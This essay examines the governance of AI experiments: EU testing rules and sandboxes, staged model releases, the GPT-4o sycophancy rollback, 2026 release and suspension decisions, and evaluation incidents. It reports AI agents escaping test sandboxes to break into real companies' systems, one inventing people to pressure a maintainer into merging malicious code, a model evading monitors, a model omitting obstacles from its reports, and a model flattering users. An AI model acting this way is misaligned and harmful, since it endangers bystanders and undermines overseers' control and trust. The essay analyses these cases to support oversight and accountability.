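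The new testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives later dates for the requirements on selling high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can apparently sell its applicant-ranking software without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. But a formal test before the sale already involves a plan, approval and consent, so a company in a hurry might skip the test.

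### Few working sandboxes

Sandboxes have been slow to open. The German article *Regulatory Sandbox*, citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that in summer 2025 only Spain had a fully working AI sandbox. Five countries were preparing one, and 16 had announced no official plans. Other countries may have opened sandboxes since then. Spain's ended in June 2026 after 44 applications and about €4.3 million in public investment, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A draft Spanish law would allow new sandboxes, according to Nuevo Crónica's *IA*.

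The three phases of the Spanish programme were training and advice on the law, adapting the AI systems, and checking that they complied. This seems more like help with compliance than an experiment on the public. Such help can prevent harm, because a company may correct a fault before anyone is exposed to it, but it produces little evidence about how a system affects people.

### Too heavy or too weak

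Small developers have reason to find the rules demanding. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, considers supervised test environments, or sandboxes, potentially very complex and challenging for providers. Testing outside a sandbox avoids some of this difficulty, but a firm with five employees still has to write the plan, register the test, document each consent and train someone to oversee the system. The legislators concede in the Omnibus that delays in standards and national preparations made complying with the Act more burdensome than expected.

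Sandboxes are supposed to help, and small companies get priority and usually pay nothing, but they are expensive for the state. Spain's programme would have cost almost €100,000 per participant even if all 44 applicants had taken part, although it also produced guides that other companies can use. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

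*Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the Act as less stable because it is a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning. The Omnibus supports this view, since it postponed the deadline for national sandboxes with six days left. Revising rules in response to evidence is good, and the Act requires authorities to publish yearly sandbox reports or summaries that cover incidents and lessons, but this deadline moved before most countries had any experience to report.

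The stronger argument that the rules are too weak is that they provide little independent oversight. Outside a sandbox, the developer oversees its own test, and an authority's silence can count as approval. Under Article 57, the authority running a sandbox is supposed to use its discretion to support innovation, so it is both the company's adviser and its supervisor. The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so the next company to try something similar may not learn of a failed test.

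Both complaints could be right, because the burden depends too little on how a test could affect people. A test in which the recruiter sees the AI's ranking only after the interviews needs little more than data protection and a short registration. But if an AI agent sends real rejections, the authority's failure to reply within 30 days should not count as approval. Ending tacit approval for tests that affect people, and reducing the paperwork for those that don't, would protect participants better and cost small developers less.

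The United Kingdom, where financial regulators pioneered sandboxes in the 2010s, has no general AI statute with a comparable testing procedure. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Voluntary testing can start without legislation, and developers may share more with an institute that cannot fine them. But developers can refuse, and the tests mainly assess what a model can do rather than its effects on the people a company later tries it on. A British job applicant has rights under data protection and equality law, but no specific right to refuse or leave a test of the software that ranks her.

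## Releasing a model to the public and withdrawing it

The EU's rules on real-world tests apply before a company sells its system. For a chatbot, the larger experiment starts afterwards, when the developer first sees what millions of people do with it. Condition 5 allows such an experiment to grow only in deliberate steps, each taken after learning from the last. Some language model developers say they follow this method, which they call iterative deployment.

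### The argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will advance. If AI as capable as a person arrives in one sudden leap, developers can only rehearse for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI took this view when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and releasing the current one also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI had also said in an earlier statement that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, and that first-hand experience helps people take part in that conversation.

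This is close to Popper's case for piecemeal change, and some of the evidence for it is good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole task runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as support for iterative deployment, but the failures appeared during limited internal use, so the example supports small steps more than it supports public release.

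Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the argument when the company published it. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Condition 5 requires the developer to show that it learned enough from the last step to justify the next.

The size of the steps is another problem. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week (an invented rate). The table shows how many people it would seriously harm in a week at different scales.

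| Users | Expected number seriously harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 500,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 million | 5,000 | Almost 100% |

A developer who tests with 50,000 people will probably miss this harm, which is why developers say that only wide use reveals some harms. But testing with half a million people would almost certainly reveal it, and releasing the model to everyone at once would harm about a thousand times as many people to learn the same thing. This calculation assumes that somebody recognises the harm when it occurs, but in April 2025 OpenAI had a small test group and misread what it saw.

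### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI traces the fault to training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's answers. The update combined multiple changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to flatter.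 This resembles the AI agents that followed the literal wording of a task but not its intent, except that here users supplied the score.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

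A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that 52% of users prefer the flattering answer in side-by-side comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect that preference. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the preference is clear. The extra users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A larger trial protects people only if the developer measures something that would reveal the harm, and approval is a poor measure of a model that flatters. The Turkish pupils also thought well of a tutor that had lowered their exam scores.

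The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. The update was available for about two days before the first correction and about four before the rollback was complete.

OpenAI responded quickly, but it could have foreseen the flattery. It had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were so different from those the company wanted. In van de Poel's terms, failing to test for a known risk looks more like a lack of due care than epistemic ignorance.

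OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an opt-in phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a new version first. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. These changes help meet conditions 2 and 10, on monitoring and information. The opt-in phase also adds a little consent, which the process previously lacked.

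### What the rollback left in place

By 29 April, OpenAI had restored the earlier version of the model, achieving system reversibility, but this did not necessarily reverse the update's effects on users. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the update had supported delusions and destructive ideas. If someone resigned on Saturday because the model admired his business plan, restoring the old model on Tuesday did not restore his job. If the model had confirmed a user's suspicions about her family, she may have gone on believing them without knowing that a faulty update was involved.

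Some of the flattery could also have remained in ChatGPT after the model was withdrawn, because ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

None of the changes OpenAI listed was for people who had already acted on the model's advice. Compensating them would have been difficult, because it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a resignation. But the company could have notified everyone who had used the update that its advice over those days had been too agreeable and that they might want to reconsider decisions based on it. This would have taken little effort and reversed some effects while people could still change their decisions.

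### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the choices in ChatGPT, and many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend or partner and mourned its loss. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days.

The April rollback had returned people to a model they knew, but the August withdrawal took that model away. By then GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about fifteen months. Collingridge's control dilemma applies here to individuals, because the longer someone relies on a model, the harder it is for her to lose it. She can be locked in to one particular model (condition 6) even though dozens of other chatbots are available.

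The protests do not show that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. Attachment to a model may be a sign of the emotional over-reliance that OpenAI had named as a safety concern in May, after the rollback. But even an unhealthy dependence does not justify withdrawing a model overnight. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually, even for patients who should never have taken them.

As with the rescue robot in the corridor, the developer needs a safe way to withdraw a model as well as the power to do so. It could close an old model to new users first, so that no one else comes to depend on it, and give existing users several months' notice to move their work to another model and save their conversations. Medical codes recognise a similar duty concerning participants' access to a treatment after a trial ends. If a model is dangerous to others, the developer may have to switch it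 off at once, but replacing one product with a newer one is rarely that urgent.

### Published weights

OpenAI could withdraw both versions because they ran on computers it controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after the GPT-4o rollback that a developer can't roll back an open model. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but can't make them.

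Publishing weights also removes most of the developer's containment. Many safeguards on a hosted model are separate programs that check requests and answers, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. Developers can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can undo this with further training. From the day of release, the developer can therefore meet condition 3, on adapting or stopping the experiment, only for the copies it runs itself.

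There are still good arguments for open weights. If GPT-4o's users had had their own copies, nobody could have taken the model away from them, although that would also have been true if the withdrawal had been necessary. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions lower costs, the freedom to adapt a model to specialised tasks and independence from a company's subscription. Open weights also provide a form of resilience (condition 7), because a hospital that runs its own model keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt.

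A reasonable compromise is for the developer to run the model on its own servers first, where it can still shut the model down, and to publish the weights once experience suggests that the worst misuse would be tolerable without any safeguards. Competition limits the benefit of waiting. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, withholding a dangerous capability mainly delays its spread, and the delay helps only if someone uses it, for example to repair software that the next open model could attack.

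### Release decisions in 2026

In 2026, developers began to release models that they themselves considered dangerous without safeguards. The table lists the main decisions.

| Model | Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | Suspended three days after release | US government and Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Released, with limits on cyber capabilities | OpenAI |
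| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Shelved before release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October | Released to most paying ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Released | OpenAI |

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defending computer systems. This is a sensible way to scale up, because it limits who gets the dangerous capability as well as how many people get the model.

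Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the order gave no specific details of the concern, and says that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argues that no developer could release a leading model under that standard, since none can make its safeguards perfect.

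The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, which no order could have recalled. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

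Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, though if its tests are accurate, the suspension did little to keep the reported capability from attackers. Its point about the number of users is less convincing. When a model has been available to hundreds of millions of people for only three days, there has been very little time to learn from its use, so a cautious authority has more reason to intervene then than a year later. The users had also had little time to become dependent on it. There was no rule, known before the release, for which findings justify suspending a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability.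 The criteria seem sound, but the companies whose models would be suspended should not set the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's cybersecurity scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without guidance at each step. OpenAI released it to selected organisations first and to paying users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a separate programme gives approved defenders fewer restrictions.

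OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and tested whether it goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in none of the cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have recognised that the setting was simulated, so these results do not show how the public version will behave. Still, two tests of a similar tendency ranked the models in opposite order, which is a strong reason not to approve a model's release on the basis of the developer's own test alone.

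Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that it has more control over its written reasoning, is less likely to include incriminating information there, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. This weakens the argument for iterative deployment, which assumes that developers can see what their models do. If each new model is harder to monitor, developers learn less from each release even as the possible harm grows.

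OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Persistence is hard to separate from overstepping, because both involve continuing past an obstacle. Holding the model back before anyone outside OpenAI had used it was much better than withdrawing it after release, because there were no effects on users to reverse.

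Later releases make OpenAI's standard for releasing models less clear. By 27 October, less than eight weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had given GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also at the Critical level, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it keeps Astra's protections and costs a tenth as much per token. A price cut also scales up an experiment because it makes new uses worthwhile, such as OpenAI's example of software that reads invoices in bulk.

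Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". In passages quoted by thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well report more accurately than the shelved one, and the remaining fault may be mild enough to accept. But OpenAI both sets the standard for release and decides whether a model meets it, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

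### Who approves a release

Condition 11 requires approval by a democratically legitimised body, and none of OpenAI's decisions in the table had it. A company's board can block a release, and its members can see information that outsiders can't, but users and bystanders did not choose them. The board also answers to investors. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. Directors may still take safety seriously under such pressure.

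Outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories could correct some of the board's bias. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants them to have access comparable to that of employees, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators on this basis. They could notice if the board changed its standard, because they would see the results for the shelved model as well as the released one. But access does not give them the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that two proposals from June 2026 differ on this point. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator cannot block a release, while under Anthropic's, the government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

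In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to strengthen their internal oversight. After a meeting in early December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the statement. Amodei warns that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Illinois's audit law has the advantage that a company cannot simply withdraw from it. But an auditor checks whether a company keeps to its rules and commitments, and a company can do that and still expose the public to a risk that the public would reject.

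The table compares these arrangements with the public approval that Anthropic has proposed.

| Who reviews the release | Independent of the developer | Can block the release | Acts for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Partly | Only if the company or the law lets them | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Partly, since the company hires them | No | No |
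| Public authority with a legal mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes, through elected lawmakers |

The United States has part of the last arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and OpenAI agreed to take part, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The Fable 5 order, issued ten days after the executive order, had already shown that the government could stop a model without a finished procedure. So if no clear law governs approval, the government may improvise its interventions, which is worse for both developers and users.

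Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that release is the right time to intervene. She told Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), that a review at that point would be under great pressure to finish quickly, and that employees can misuse an unreleased model or adversaries can steal it. She would rather assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. These are good reasons to assess models earlier, but release still needs its own decision because it exposes far more people to the model. An authority that had assessed the model in the previous quarter could make that decision faster.

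Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the big laboratories are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting small firms. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. However, a small company could then publish the weights of a dangerous model without asking anyone.

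Public approval would also miss some harms. Anthropic's proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. The flattering version of GPT-4o fell into none of these categories, and an official reviewing it would have seen the same misleadingly favourable test results as OpenAI. Examining the personality of every update would require a large staff and delay many harmless changes. It would be better to require public approval for models with potentially catastrophic capabilities, and for each large expansion of access to them, while leaving ordinary updates to opt-in trials and public notice. Someone outside the company should still be able to demand the test results for those updates and order a rollback.

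Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 would extend risk assessment beyond release to training and internal use. The authorities could block a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved to match. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, which fits condition 16.

Most Americans seem to want something of this kind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He still expects a strong law to be hard to pass after the November elections, because the president opposes binding rules and overriding his veto takes two thirds of both houses. Even under a good American law, most people who use these models would have no vote. The American government cut off users in Kenya and Brazil from Fable 5, although they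 could not vote in its elections, and it would also decide for them when the next model is safe enough. Other countries could at least ask for the test results and decide for themselves whether to allow the model's release on their territory.

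## AI agents that acted on outside systems during tests

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and whoever approves the release relies on the results. In 2026, some of these tests affected people who had no part in them and didn't know they were happening. AI agents that were supposed to be solving exercises broke into the computer systems of several companies and a government agency, and one tried to trick a programmer into accepting harmful code.

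Three of the four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which an agent attacks a practice target. Testers want to know what the model could do for a criminal, so they usually switch off the filters that block such attacks in the public version. The barriers around the test are then the main protection for people outside it.

### Four incidents

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and using security flaws. OpenAI meant them to work in sealed environments without direct internet access, but on 8 July some of them got out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production system and downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune (2026) cites Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that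 the agent wasn't trying to break things and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests, and on 20 July it realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

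OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models attacked three real organisations. The models had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. They were told in their instructions that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet.

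In four of the six runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another run, the model published harmful code that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security firm. In the last run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The number of people exposed was therefore much larger than the number of organisations Anthropic counted as victims.

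The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models inside simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents live internet access, expecting them to use it to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

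In the fourth incident, OpenAI had asked an agent with internet access to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the blocks. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

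The Medicare dates in the table come from government documents published in November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Incident | First known intrusion or unauthorised action | Who noticed, and when | Those affected learn who did it | Public disclosure by the tester or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 to 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
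| Anthropic's three organisations | April | Anthropic, 23 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI's live runs | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | Before publication | August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

Stopping a test quickly after an alert gives bystanders limited protection if the alert comes late. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been acting without authorisation for up to three days. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, about three months after the earliest attack.

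The Medicare notice took longest. OpenAI sent it to a public mailbox for security tips 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording the intrusion internally. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days, apparently because it uses the American date for the intrusion.) The responsible agency, Services Australia, read the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

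### Misconfiguration and the three causes

OpenAI's case involved all three causes of unintended consequences: lack of due care, epistemic ignorance and indeterminacy. Epistemic ignorance was a cause because even the software's maker did not know about the flaw that let the agents out on 8 July, so nobody could have been expected to fix it beforehand.

But OpenAI had two months of warnings that its agents would look for such flaws:

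- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through to the internet and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing an internal software service. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the service had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

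Agents had internet access again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. A tester who has just seen agents take over a service can expect another flaw without knowing what it will be, so restarting after two days showed a lack of due care.

The difficulty of the exercises was another warning. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of those that the agents discussed in messages to one another. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the earlier finding that models game a task mostly when an honest attempt stalls. Testers need the hardest exercises to find the limit of a model's ability, so they can't remove every unsolved one, but they can check that each has an intended solution.

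Those messages made the agents' behavior indeterminate. Agents left notes in a shared internal service, and later agents found them and built on them. OpenAI also trained its research model during the weeks when this was possible, and the training rewarded some of the improvised cooperation. The agents' behavior in July therefore depended partly on what other agents had done in May, and inspecting the model in April could not have revealed it. Staff could still have interrupted the process by deleting the notes and pausing the training. Another team had seen the notes, but the managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't know how significant the notes were. This was a failure of condition 9, on clear responsibilities.

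Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misconfiguration that resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The machines were misconfigured, but that doesn't explain why nobody checked them. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic itself lists validating the connections beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Since this check would have been easy, the cause was a lack of due care.

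Only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in an attack on a real organisation. That rate measures how seldom the models attacked outsiders, so it doesn't support the objection that only hindsight makes the open connection look easy to find. The objection is stronger for the harmful code that ended up inside a security firm. The model had never heard of the firm, whose scanner installed the code automatically. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that chain of events, but Anthropic didn't need to, because a properly sealed environment would have blocked that route to the outside and every other one.

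AISI's main mistake was its decision to keep allowing live access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Some of its task instructions were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no permitted solution. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, however, agents also overstepped in some runs where they could have completed the task as intended. AISI may deserve some allowance for not expecting the invented identities, which were new to it. It had less excuse for overlooking the more general danger to outsiders, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's agents began.

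Timing also matters because an incident in one organisation's tests can warn others. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, and one of them involved Mythos 5, the model behind most of AISI's problems. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, but an immediate warning to everyone testing that model could have reached AISI before the first unauthorised action on 25 July.

The Medicare intrusion is the closest of the four to epistemic ignorance, because a question about health spending gives little reason to expect an attack. Ignorance is still a weak excuse, because in May OpenAI's agents had already tried to access outside material without permission when they got stuck on an ordinary task. The month-long delay in telling Australia about the known intrusion is easier to classify, because no property of an AI system caused it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took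 ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

### Whether the tests needed the live internet

Condition 1 allows an experiment only if there is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. The ExploitGym exercises didn't require live internet access, which is why OpenAI tried to prevent it. Access also spoiled the measurement, because an agent that looks for the answers online doesn't show whether it can find the flaw itself. Anthropic's exercises didn't require live access either, because the secret was on a machine in the simulated network.

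AISI allowed internet access because its agents needed tools and because a human attacker would also have the internet. It could have met the first need by supplying copies of the tools or by opening a connection only to approved sources, and it already used such fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. The second reason is stronger, but it doesn't require a connection that lets an agent write to strangers.

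Live access was most useful in the Medicare case, because the task was to look things up on the web. Stored copies of web pages could replace much of that access. They go out of date and leave things out, but they also make a test easier to repeat. Read-only access is less safe than it sounds, because every request still goes to someone else's server. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that the company should train its leading models without live internet access.

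AISI has also shown that a simulation can reveal this behaviour. In the fully simulated test that Eastern Eye reported, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 6.3% of runs. Sol overstepped in one of 35 live runs (2.9%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 15%, so the live result is compatible with the simulated one. The tasks and the definitions of a violation differed, so this does not prove that the simulation was accurate. But the simulation revealed a dangerous tendency much more clearly than the live runs did, and without exposing a real maintainer to it.

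### The case for realism

The best argument for live testing is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so it could pass every simulation and still cause harm in real use. AISI's result for Astra came from a simulation, so this doubt applies to it.

Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after finding evidence that the target was real. A model like this would look more dangerous in a simulation than it is outside, because it attacks only what it takes to be part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real in all four of its runs but carried on each time, in two of them reasoning that the company must belong to the exercise. A simulated result can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on the model and how it interprets the test.

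Live access doesn't solve this problem. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it published the harmful code. In its written reasoning, it had noted that publishing it for real would be wrong, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the calendar showed the year 2026. AISI also can't be certain when its agents' reasoning treated the setting as real. Live testing therefore exposes bystanders to real consequences without ensuring that the model treats them as real, which the argument for realism requires.

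Testers have safer ways to learn how much it matters whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They can make simulations more convincing, record how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, and compare the results with logs from supervised everyday use. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking such recognition and setting levels at which further work is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

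A simulation would leave some uncertainty, because nobody building one would have thought to include the security firm's scanner. If that makes a live test necessary, it could begin with companies that agree to be targets and know when it will take place, with all other connections blocked. Condition 5, on scaling up, would then apply to the people exposed as well as to the model's abilities.

A realistic test also doesn't need false or missing instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if their instructions had clearly explained which systems were off limits. OpenAI reports that its agents' tendency to attack outside the permitted area can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. Those experiments are preliminary. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do have reason to leave some safeguards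 off, but they would lose little information about how well an agent attacks if they limited whom it may attack, just as professional security testers work within an agreed area.

### Pauses and safety cases

All three organisations stopped tests after their incidents. AISI ended the related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

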